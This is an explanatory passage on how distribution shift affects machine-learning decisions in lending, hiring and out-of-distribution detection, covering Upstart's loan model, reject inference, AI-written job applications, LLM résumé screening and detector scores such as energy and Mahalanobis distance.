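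In the third quarter of that year, Upstart received over two million applications, its most in three years. But its models detected signs of economic stress, and they approved fewer people, raised interest rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. Upstart's own index of economic risk rose in July and August, then fell back. The conversion rate, the share of legitimate rate inquiries that lead to a loan, fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third, though it was still higher than the 16.3% of a year earlier (Upstart, 2025).

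Upstart made 428,056 loans that quarter. At the previous conversion rate it would have made about 69,000 more, though not all of the difference was due to refusals. Some people turned down offers that had become more expensive, and the company's advertising had reached people who were somewhat less likely to qualify.

Chief executive David Girouard told investors, "The system is behaving exactly as it was designed" (Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). Later in the same call he said that the model was "maybe overreacting", and added that this was better than reacting too little. The company's shares opened 14.8% lower the next day, and an analyst at Jefferies called the explanation confusing (American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025)).

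The two statements are compatible, because a system can follow its design and still overreact if the design gives too much weight to recent data. Paul Gu, Upstart's chief technology officer, attributed part of the reaction to sampling error, because even Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the whole economy.

Suppose the true default rate is constant at 5%. In a sample of 10,000 recent loans, chance alone will usually put the observed rate between 4.6% and 5.4%. In a group of only 500 loans, such as borrowers in one line of work, the range is about 3.1% to 6.9%. A model that responds to every rise in defaults will often tighten lending when the underlying risk hasn't changed, but one that waits for more data will be slow to respond to a real recession. Gu said that changes to Upstart's calibration method should halve the unwanted month-to-month variation.

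Upstart also said its loans were performing exceptionally well. This doesn't show whether its caution was justified, because a lender's loans can perform well whether the applicants it refused were bad risks or good ones. To find out, Upstart would have to know whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

### Refusals that never turn out to be wrong

Upstart's difficulty is the problem of selective labels again: lenders see outcomes only for the loans they grant.

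Suppose a lender approves anyone with a predicted default risk below 10%, and its model is right about people with long credit histories but too pessimistic about people with short ones:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Predicted risk | 5% | 15% |
| True risk | 5% | 8% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |
| Outcomes the lender sees | 30 defaults, 570 repaid | None |

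The model looks perfectly calibrated in the lender's records, because it predicted a 5% default rate and 5% of borrowers defaulted. But it rejected 400 applicants it should have approved, 368 of whom would have repaid. Retraining on the new loans won't help, because none of them went to people with short credit histories.

If the model makes the opposite error and predicts 8% for the applicants with short histories when their true risk is 15%, the lender approves them, sees about 60 defaults instead of the expected 32, and corrects the model. Lenders therefore tend to discover when they have been too generous but not when they have been too strict. The same happens after a shift. If a lender stops lending to restaurant workers in a recession, its own data will not show when they have become good risks again.

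If a lender also tests its model only on loans it approved, the test leaves out the applicants who looked riskiest. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that such a test overestimates how well the model will do on all applicants.

The missing outcomes can also bias the model itself, as in the earlier spam filter example, if the lender's decisions depended on something outside the data. If a loan officer refused people because of court judgments for unpaid debt that are missing from the data, approved applicants are safer than refused ones with identical records, and a model fitted only to approved applicants will underestimate the risk of default among all applicants.

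### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Since at least the 1990s, lenders have tried to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The simplest method fits a model to approved applicants, uses it to label each refused applicant as a likely defaulter or repayer, and then fits a new model to everyone. Any error in the first model carries over into the labels. In another method, called parcelling, the lender assumes that refused applicants default more often than approved ones with similar scores, and chooses how much more often. The lender can also give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones, but this fails if no approved applicants do.

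All of these methods replace missing data with an assumption. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) shows how much the estimated default rate can depend on that assumption by re-examining a German bank's 9,780 applications for consumer credit. The bank approved 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers (4.2%) defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would be 1.7% if none of the 5,780 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 61% if all of them would have. A more plausible guess, that refused applicants were three times as risky as approved ones, gives 9.2%. The repayment records fit all three figures equally well.

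A statistical correction can narrow this range only by assuming something about how the bank's decisions relate to default. The paper reproduces an earlier correction and concludes that the data do not identify the effect that correction was meant to address. The criticism is notable because its author helped write the original analysis.

To test reject inference properly, a lender must approve some applicants at random, including ones it would normally refuse. This is expensive, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out, so most studies test their methods on approved applicants instead. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik, who had access to rarer data, found in 2004 that the assumptions behind reject inference hold only under narrow conditions.

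Kozodoi and colleagues also had loans that a lender had approved at random. Their version of reject inference did better than the alternatives, but they concluded that the whole approach has "modest potential". They gained more from using the refused applications to evaluate a model than from using them to train one. Their evaluation method averages over many possible outcomes for the refused applicants, and they estimate that using it to decide how many people to approve would raise profits by about 8%. Three of the five researchers worked for the lender Monedo at the time. This might have made them too favourable to their methods, but it hardly explains their pessimism about reject inference.

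The random loans are the most valuable part of that study because they supply the missing outcomes directly. Employers could also explore deliberately, since they too lack outcomes for the people they don't hire.

### Thin files

Some applicants are hard to assess because their credit reports contain very little. A young person or a recent immigrant might have one credit card and no loans. They are an unusual kind of edge case, since the training data may include millions of people like them but has little information about each one.

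Suppose half of the applicants with thin files have a true default risk of 2% and the other half 14%, but their files look the same. The best possible model predicts 8% for all of them, and its predictions are perfectly calibrated. A lender with a cutoff of 5% will refuse everyone, including the half with a 2% risk. With fuller files, it could approve that half. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the individual applicant.

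Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used American credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because their credit reports contain limited information rather than because the model fits them poorly. They estimate that making the scores equally precise for everyone would reduce these groups' disadvantage in mortgage approvals by about half. That estimate comes from an economic model of the mortgage market and depends on its assumptions about how lenders and borrowers would respond.

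Thin files and selective labels can reinforce each other. An applicant refused because of a thin file doesn't get the loan that would have added to it.

### Models that held up

Some machine learning models have performed well during economic shocks. *Did fintech loans default more during the Covid-19 pandemic?* examines a commercial loan rating that uses AI and data from outside credit reports. The rating continued to perform well during the pandemic and contained information that a traditional credit risk measure lacked. *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* uses data from a Chinese financial technology company from May to September 2017, when a regulatory change made credit scarcer. After the shock, a machine learning model with unconventional data predicted defaults and losses better than traditional models.

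Both studies are hard for outsiders to check because they rely on a company's proprietary rating or data. The Chinese result is also only relative, and a model can outperform other models while becoming less accurate. The pandemic was a milder test for credit models than the rise in unemployment suggests, because government payments and pauses on debt repayment helped many borrowers who might otherwise have defaulted.

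In another case, only the ranking of borrowers stayed as accurate on later loans. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, fitted three types of model to 2013 loans from the American lender LendingClub and tested them on loans from 2016. The AUROCs were modest but stable, at 0.61 to 0.65 on 2013 loans and 0.62 to 0.66 on 2016 loans. However, the recorded default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, so the predicted probabilities were too low. Moving every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale removed between 64% and 93% of the calibration error. A lender could not have made this correction at the time, because it requires knowing the 2016 default rate.

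Even the rise in defaults may be partly an artefact of label delay. The dataset leaves out loans that had not yet been resolved, and recent loans have had less time to be repaid. Suppose 15 of 100 recent loans have defaulted, 35 have been repaid early, and 50 are still being repaid. The recorded default rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. If three of the remaining 50 default, the final rate will be 18%. Shoeibi and colleagues say that the available data can't show how much of the increase was real.

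### What banks and refused borrowers are told

The main American guidance on these risks was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced it with the jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on how to examine credit scoring models (Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026)).

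The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it asks them to match their controls to the size and risk of their models. It is not binding, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026)). The guidance covers conventional machine learning models but excludes generative AI and AI agents (Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026)). It therefore applies to a boosted-tree model that predicts defaults but not to a chatbot-style model that reads loan applications. Many banks also track the population stability index, which measures how far the mix of applicants or scores has moved since they built the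 model.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the credit bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant about their right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Both laws apply even when the lender uses a complicated model.

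These notices cover the applicant's record but not the model's reliability. A lender might cite a recent missed payment, but it doesn't have to disclose that it fitted the model when missed payments implied a different risk of default. A borrower can dispute a payment wrongly recorded as missed, but has nothing to dispute if the record is accurate, even if the model gives it too much weight.

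## What has distribution shift done to hiring decisions?

Employers may never learn whether an employee is good at the job as clearly as lenders eventually learn whether a borrower repaid. Developers of hiring models therefore have to pick a substitute measure of job performance.

Most of these models rank applicants for a first interview. The easiest outcome for them to predict is whether a recruiter would have chosen to interview the applicant, because every past application has that outcome. However, a model trained this way copies the recruiters' mistakes. It could instead predict whether an applicant would get the job if interviewed, but that outcome is known only for applicants who were interviewed. Some developers count everyone else as a failure, which brings back the recruiters' mistakes. Job performance is closest to what employers care about, but data on it is the scarcest.

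*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses records from a large American company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Of the 48,719 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, 2,617 got an interview and roughly 300 got a job. The records included performance ratings for only 296 people. If the qualities of a good employee changed, a company hiring about 150 people a year would need a long time to learn this from its own records.

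Hiring models can also fail without distribution shift. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool that had learned from past data to penalize the word "women". This failure came from bias in the training data rather than from a difference between that data and new applicants.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made it easy to tailor a cover letter to a job. Two research teams studied the effect on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post short digital jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a proposal. In April 2023 the site added a tool that drafts a proposal from the job description with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

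Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.5 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap between each letter's keywords and the job description's, and counted a callback whenever an employer opened a private chat with the freelancer. After the tool appeared, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers by 79%.

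Freelancers used the tool for only about 17% of letters. The link may have weakened so much because employers could not tell which letters those were, and so had reason to discount all well-tailored letters. Some freelancers also had access to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, so the site's tool may not be the only cause. Employers seem to have relied a little more on past work instead, since the link between freelancers' review scores and callbacks strengthened by 5%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to a hire, though they call this result preliminary.

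Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, covered a longer period, from 2021 to July 2024, and about 61,000 coding jobs. They had a language model grade how specific and relevant each proposal was to the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. They also knew whether the freelancer who got the job completed it with a five-star rating:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 5.2 | 7.5 |
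| Price cut that would help a freelancer as much as one extra point | about $9 | about $3 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | none |

The higher average grade is a covariate shift, because the mix of proposals changed. Grades are also no longer linked to five-star completions, which is a concept shift because the same grade now implies a different chance of success. The "after" figure is based on only 1,659 hires, but its margin of error is small enough to rule out the old value. Like a lender's records, the data on completed jobs leave out everyone employers turned down.

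Galdin and Silbert then estimated the effect of proposals carrying no information. They used data from before ChatGPT to build an economic model in which more able freelancers find it easier to write a good proposal, and then removed the proposals. Employers in the simulation could still see prices, reputations and other characteristics, but these explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to charge more, so they were hired less when employers had little besides price to judge them by.

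This is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. The employers in the simulation were also slightly better off overall, because they paid lower wages.

### What a screening model would have done

Both studies observed human employers, who could change their minds about cover letters. A screening model can't do that until someone retrains it.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are able to do a job. Before AI, 80% of the able applicants and 20% of the others write a tailored letter. Then half of each group start using AI, which tailors every letter:

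| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants with a tailored letter | 160 | 180 |
| Other applicants with a tailored letter | 160 | 480 |
| Share of tailored letters that come from able applicants | 50% | 27% |

A model fitted to the old applications still gives everyone with a tailored letter a 50% chance of being able, and everyone else about 6%, so it predicts 350 able applicants when there are 200. The new letters need not look unusual, because the old data contained plenty of tailored letters. As with the solar panels, the cause is a variable missing from the data, here whether the applicant used AI.

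Galdin and Silbert avoided this problem in their own research. They decided against measuring the quality of proposals with a model trained on which ones succeeded before ChatGPT, because the features that predicted success then depended on how the market worked at the time.

Neither study tested a real screening model, so it is uncertain how far the problem extends to them. Many models rely on degrees and previous jobs, which are harder to invent than a show of interest. A model trained on applications from 2024 would already have learned that tailoring means little. Employers on Freelancer.com can also fall back on public reviews, which most other employers lack, so the loss could be worse for a company that hires people straight out of school. Applicants may also start writing for the model, which would make its predictions performative.

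Galdin suggests that employers use live tests, or hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest (Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*). Either would give the employer evidence that doesn't depend on the application's wording. A trial contract would also produce an outcome that could be used to train a model.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

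Like a lender, an employer that interviews only the applicants its model ranks highly has a selective labels problem, because it doesn't learn how the others would have performed. Li and colleagues propose also interviewing some applicants for whom the model has little training data.

The usual approach is static supervised learning. The company fits a model to past interviewees, then uses it unchanged to rank new applicants.

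In updated supervised learning, the company keeps adding outcomes to the training data and refitting the model, as Li and colleagues did after every 100 applicants. Such a model can learn about a change, but mainly among the kinds of people it already selects.

Their alternative is an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which retrains in the same way but adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance of getting the job + α · B

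B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of the candidate's features, x̄ is the average of those features, and V is a matrix of how much candidates in the training data varied on them. B is large for a candidate who is far from average on features that varied little in the training data. Li and colleagues set α to 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval, and the rule ranks candidates by how good they might plausibly be.

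With a single yes-or-no feature the arithmetic is simple. If k of n past interviewees had the feature, then for a new candidate who has it:

B = √((1 − k/n) / k)

Suppose 26 of 2,600 past interviewees had a theatre degree. B is then 0.195 for a theatre graduate, which makes the bonus 0.38. If the model predicts a 10% chance of getting the job, the graduate's score is 0.48. Someone without a theatre degree gets almost no bonus, so a predicted chance of 30% gives a score of about 0.30. The theatre graduate therefore gets the interview. After 100 more interviews with theatre graduates, the bonus falls to 0.17. If the predictions haven't changed, the theatre graduate now scores 0.27, and the other candidate gets the interview.

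The Thai eye-screening system handled uncertainty in the opposite way, by refusing to grade poor-quality images. The UCB rule makes sense in hiring because interviewing an unsuitable candidate wastes only a few hours of staff time, whereas a patient whose image is graded wrongly could lose their sight.

Li and colleagues trained their models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. Each model selected as many people as the company's recruiters had:

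| | Estimated share of interviewees who get the job | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Updated supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% |
| UCB rule | 27% | 24.3% |

About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic. The UCB rule favours rare combinations of features, so it favoured these groups, which were rare in the data, without being programmed to do so. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black or Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' figure.

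The five-point gap between the two models may be a loss caused by exploring. The gap seemed to close by the end of the period, but the estimates were too noisy to confirm this.

The two models' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the people they selected were never interviewed. The researchers inferred those people's chances from similar applicants who were. This would overstate the models' success if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data didn't record. To check, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. If recruiters could spot such weaknesses, the strict ones' picks should have been more likely to get the job than the lenient ones' picks, but they weren't.

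Getting the job is also an imperfect measure, since it depends on the judgment of the company's managers. Among the few employees with performance ratings or promotion records, the models' scores were either positively correlated with later success or not clearly related to it. The recruiters' preferences were negatively correlated with later success, if at all.

### When a group of applicants changes

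The 16 months of real data were too short to show either model adapting to a change, so Li and colleagues simulated a concept shift. They kept the real applicants' features but invented their outcomes, so that one racial group's chance of getting the job after an interview rose steadily to 100% during 2018 while the other groups' chances stayed the same. They then scored people who applied in early 2019 with each model as it stood at various dates in 2018.

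When Black applicants were the group that improved, the UCB rule detected the change quickly and by the end of the year selected almost nobody else. Updated supervised learning detected it much more slowly, because it had selected few Black applicants and so had little data on their improved outcomes. A static model would never have detected it. Updated supervised learning adapted much faster when the improving group was White or Asian, since it was already selecting many applicants from those groups.

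The researchers also simulated a decline in Black or Hispanic applicants' chances. The UCB rule soon selected far fewer of them for interviews but kept selecting a small number, which would let it detect a recovery in their chances.

The speeds in the simulation are not forecasts, because real groups don't improve this dramatically and the simulation gave the models an outcome for everyone they selected. But the simulation does show that updating a model may not be enough, because how quickly the model detects a change in a group depends on how many people it selects from that group.

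### The same qualifications in a different form

Employers can now use a large language model to read résumés directly. Résumés vary in template, length and polish, and software may scramble the layout when it extracts the text. These differences shouldn't affect the hiring decision, but they are a covariate shift if the model's training data included few similar résumés.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether a résumé's presentation affects how LLMs screen it. They invented 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. They wrote each candidate's résumé as a list of bullet points, then made four more versions: a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of layout errors that text extraction causes.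 An automatic check discarded any version that changed the candidate's qualifications.

Each model scored one résumé at a time, and the researchers then compared the scores of pairs of candidates. Validity is the share of pairs with unequal qualifications in which the stronger candidate scored higher. The other measure is how often the result for a pair changed when both résumés took a different form:

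| Model | Validity | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.644 | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.576 | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.551 | 28.5% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.488 | 4.0% |

Even the most valid model changed its decision on almost three pairs in ten. Keyword search was much more stable, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because the résumés were deliberately rewritten to keep most of the relevant phrases. Keyword search was also poor at finding the stronger candidate.

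The format of the prompt also mattered. Llama-3.1's validity was only 0.622 when the researchers gave it plain text instead of the chat format its developer had trained it to use. An employer could therefore make the same model perform worse on the same résumés by changing only the prompt's format.

A changed decision may correct an old error, so the figures don't mean that 29.6% of applicants would get the wrong result. The count also includes cases where a tie became a preference or the reverse. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, and for those neither order would have been wrong.

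The models were also small, freely downloadable and far behind the best models of 2026, and the candidates were synthetic. Chen and Xiao did not test any commercial screening product. In an analysis of Qwen2.5-7B alone, layout errors changed the most decisions (47.2%), followed by AI polish (40.4%). If that pattern holds elsewhere, an employer that replaces its PDF-reading software could change its shortlist, much as the mammography upgrade changed Mia's recall rate in Scotland.

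### Personality scores and automated interviews

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports similar instability in two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate a job applicant's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. The vendors treated these sources as interchangeable, but both products gave substantially different scores depending on which one they received. Crystal's scores also often differed between a PDF and a plain-text copy of the same résumé.

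A person's personality doesn't depend on the file format, so at least one of the two scores must be wrong. Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results. A common standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals is a correlation of at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, between repeated measurements. Reliability alone would not make these products useful, because a test can be consistently wrong. Psychologists also still dispute whether personality tests belong in hiring. The audit dates from 2022, so it may not describe the current versions.

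Rhea and colleagues describe a test that one of them, the journalist Hilke Schellmann, ran on software that interviews job candidates by phone. The software gave a score for "English competency" even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese. This is semantic shift, and the software should have declined to give a score.

Answers in English from candidates with unfamiliar accents or speech impairments pose a different problem, closer to covariate shift, because these answers do deserve a score. If the software first turns speech into text, it may transcribe some words wrongly and then grade an answer the candidate never gave. Schellmann's test doesn't measure how often this happens, but it does show that a plausible score is no evidence that the software interpreted the speech correctly.

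### What hiring rules test

In 2022, American rules on hiring tools mostly concerned differences between groups. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978, address disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms members of a protected group at a higher rate than others. Rhea and colleagues note that many audits of hiring systems therefore focus on disparate impact. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and requires employers to tell applicants about the tools before using them.

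An audit that only compares selection rates between groups can't detect that a model has stopped working. Suppose a model selects 50 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women, and half of the people it selects are good at the job. After a distribution shift, it still selects 50 of each, but only a fifth of them are good at the job. The selection rate is still 10% for both groups, so the audit result is the same. A model that picked people at random would usually pass the audit too.

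The 1978 guidelines require employers to validate a selection method mainly when it has a disparate impact, and they set no fixed interval for repeating the study. European rules come closer to requiring tests of stability over time. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classed hiring systems as high-risk, and the version that became law in 2024 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

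## Can a system tell that a single input is unlike its training data?

The phone-interview software would have needed to recognize speech unlike its training data to avoid scoring German speech for "English competency". Researchers have devised dozens of methods for this task, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, most of them for image classifiers. These methods judge one input at a time, unlike tests that compare whole batches. They work well on some unfamiliar inputs and barely beat guessing on others, and a developer rarely knows beforehand which kind will turn up. The most sweeping criticism of these methods is *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one who studied hiring).

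### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input, and the score should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The detector accepts the input if s(x) reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise. The developer can set the threshold without OOD examples, for instance so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out in-distribution inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold. Lower is better, and a random score has an FPR95 of 95%.

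AUROC covers all thresholds. Here it is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD one. AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. If the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a respectable AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to an FPR95 of 60%, which means the detector misses 60% of OOD inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

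### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = largest value of exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using a classifier's highest softmax probability as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, while warning that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence. The method requires only that unfamiliar inputs get lower probabilities than familiar ones, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. The network that Hein and colleagues tested met this condition. It was far too confident about house numbers, but less confident about them than about familiar pictures.

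Softmax throws away some information, because adding the same number to every class's raw score (its logit) leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(f_k), summed over all classes k

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector scores each input by s(x) = −E(x). Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits (9, 1, 0) for one input and (3, −5, −6) for another. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the softmax confidence is 99.95% for both, but the energies are about −9 and −3. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a similar real pair, in which the network's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

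Unfamiliar inputs tend to have smaller logits, and so higher energy, than familiar ones, but training doesn't enforce this. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites an argument that training with the cross-entropy loss pushes down the energy of the training examples. But that loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it would not change if every logit for an example rose or fell by the same amount. The link between energy and familiarity can also reverse. If an input moves far from the data in a direction that makes the winning logit grow, its energy falls and it looks increasingly familiar.

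Some classes also routinely get larger logits than others. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy.

### Distance from the training data

Other detectors look one step earlier, at the features that the network computes just before its logits. Call this list of numbers z. The Mahalanobis score measures how far z lies from the nearest class average μ_c:

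s(x) = −min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within classes and how the features vary together. If two features are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a 5-unit difference in the first adds 25 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the second adds only 0.25. The formula has the same form as the unfamiliarity bonus in the hiring study.

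The Mahalanobis score treats each class as one bell-shaped cloud. A nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption by using the distance to the k-th closest training example:

s(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The price is that the system has to store the training features and search them for every new input.

### Disagreement among models

A developer can also train several networks and see whether they agree. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the uncertainty of their averaged prediction splits into two parts:

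H(average prediction) = average H of the individual predictions + disagreement

Suppose one network assigns 99% probability to "cat" and 1% to "dog", and another does the reverse. Their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is only 0.06, so about 0.63 of the total comes from disagreement. If both networks had assigned 50–50, the total would still be 0.69, but with no disagreement. An unfamiliar picture should make the networks disagree, while an ambiguous one should lead each network to split its probability between the classes.

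Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still occur. In their demonstration, a small classifier built on fixed features became worse at detecting them as the amount of familiar training data increased.

The effect may be weaker in large networks, but the 50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet still differed widely in accuracy on pixelated pictures.

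### Why a high likelihood does not show that an input is familiar

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, p(x), so a detector can use it to compute s(x) = ln p(x) and flag inputs with low scores. Such a detector can miss inputs unlike the training data. For example, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like the ones they learned from. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) shows that, for one simple type of model, this failure would persist whatever values the parameters took, so more training would not fix it.

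Part of the explanation is that a distribution's most probable point can be unlike anything the distribution produces. Suppose a picture has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest for the uniform grey picture in which every value is exactly 0, and is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher there than for an ordinary draw. Yet the draws are all noisy pictures about 55 units (√3072) from the grey one, and practically none is closer than 50. A likelihood detector would still rate the grey picture as extremely familiar. Pictures of house numbers are plainer than photographs of animals, and may receive high likelihoods for the same reason.

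One remedy is to test whether an input is typical, for example by checking that it lies about 55 units from the centre. But Li and colleagues point out that the choice of test is arbitrary. The grey picture fails the distance test but passes a test that checks whether its average pixel value is close to 0.

They also have a more basic objection, which follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that x is OOD = [p(x|OOD) / p(x|familiar)] × prior odds

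A better model of the training data can be a worse detector of OOD inputs. This is because a generative model estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely an input is among familiar data. In one example, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers flags those far from 0 on either side, so it can reject a familiar −2 and accept an OOD 0.5. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger numbers as stranger and gets 0.92, the best possible AUROC here.

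Generative models can still be useful for detecting OOD inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* notes that other researchers have done this by using different measures or changing the training.

### Training on outliers

If the numerator is missing, a developer can try to supply it with examples. In outlier exposure, the network trains on a second collection of images that belong to none of its classes, and the loss rewards it for being unsure about them:

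loss = average L(f(x), y) on the training data + α · average L(f(x′), u) on the outliers

Here u gives every class the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers count.

Li and colleagues tried this with a network for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It improved detection on most collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers they had used. But accuracy fell by over 10% under covariate shift, when pictures of familiar objects were blurred, noisy or otherwise changed. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images becomes worse at recognizing a familiar object that looks a little different. For a hospital that has just bought a new scanner, that loss of accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

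Adding an "other" class has similar limits. The same researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Uncertain is not the same as unfamiliar

According to Li and colleagues, better formulas won't solve the underlying problem. A classifier's probabilities show whether its choice of label is uncertain, and its features show whether an input resembles the training examples in the respects that separate the classes. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and ordinary training doesn't reward the network for learning this.

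One network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped with those for cats. It was 95% accurate on its own classes, but using the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

To see whether larger networks have the same problem, researchers trained a linear classifier on the networks' features for both ImageNet photographs and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The classifier was trained with labels showing which images were OOD, which no real detector has, and it still could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might have found further differences.

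Even when the features distinguish an unusual input from the training data, it may be unclear which ones a detector should use. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required OOD examples, and in one network the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

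A network can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network is reasonably unsure which one to name, even when the photograph is familiar. Confidence-based scores separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, for which they had no class, as about familiar photographs.

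Detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted well over half of the unfamiliar ones. Averaged across 14 networks and three OOD collections, this false positive rate (FPR95) was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and over 60% for energy and two other scores based on the logits.

Larger models with broader training did better, but the improvement was slow and did not eliminate errors. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes, the softmax score's FPR95 was 77.4% for a standard ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the largest model, which was trained on a huge set of internet images. Even with that model's features, the classifier trained with the answers still had an error rate above 5%.

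### What the training data cannot settle

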